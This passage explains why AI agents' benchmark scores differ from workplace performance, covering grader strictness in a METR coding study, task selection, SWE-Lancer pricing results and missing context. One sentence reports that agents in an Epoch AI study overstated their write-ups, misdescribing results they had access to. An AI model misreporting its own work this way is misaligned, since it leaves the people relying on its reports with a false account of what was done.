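The clearest evidence of how the choice of grader affects results comes from a small 2025 METR study, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to merge, usually because it lacked tests or documentation or was badly written. Both assessments covered the same code, so the drop from 38% to zero was due entirely to the reviewers' stricter standard. Much of the missing work was routine, and newer models may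 do better at it.

Results also depend heavily on the task. The success rate of OpenAI's agents ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work. Tests also differ from real work because of how evaluators select tasks. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Scores on such tasks will rise quickly if the developers have guessed well. Office jobs are not selected this way, and some of them may stay out of reach for much longer.

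The length of a task alone can be a poor guide to how well an agent will perform in a workplace. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer is a test built from freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid for it. A higher price should usually mean more hours of work, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR's researcher could not explain this result.

To find a weakness in the agents themselves, evaluators have to hold the task and the grader fixed and compare agents with people. In METR's philosophy task, which comes closest to this, people and models scored the same arguments and the people did better, so neither an impossible task nor an unfair standard explains the difference. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's study also reflect a weakness in the agents, because the agents had access to the results they misdescribed.

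Failures caused by missing context are harder to classify. An agent that does not know what colleagues agreed in a meeting will fail where an employee succeeds, but the employee would also fail without that knowledge. OpenAI could measure how much this matters by rerunning a sample of failed jobs and giving the agent everything the researcher knew. If most then succeeded, companies could close much of the gap between tests and work by keeping better records, without a better model.
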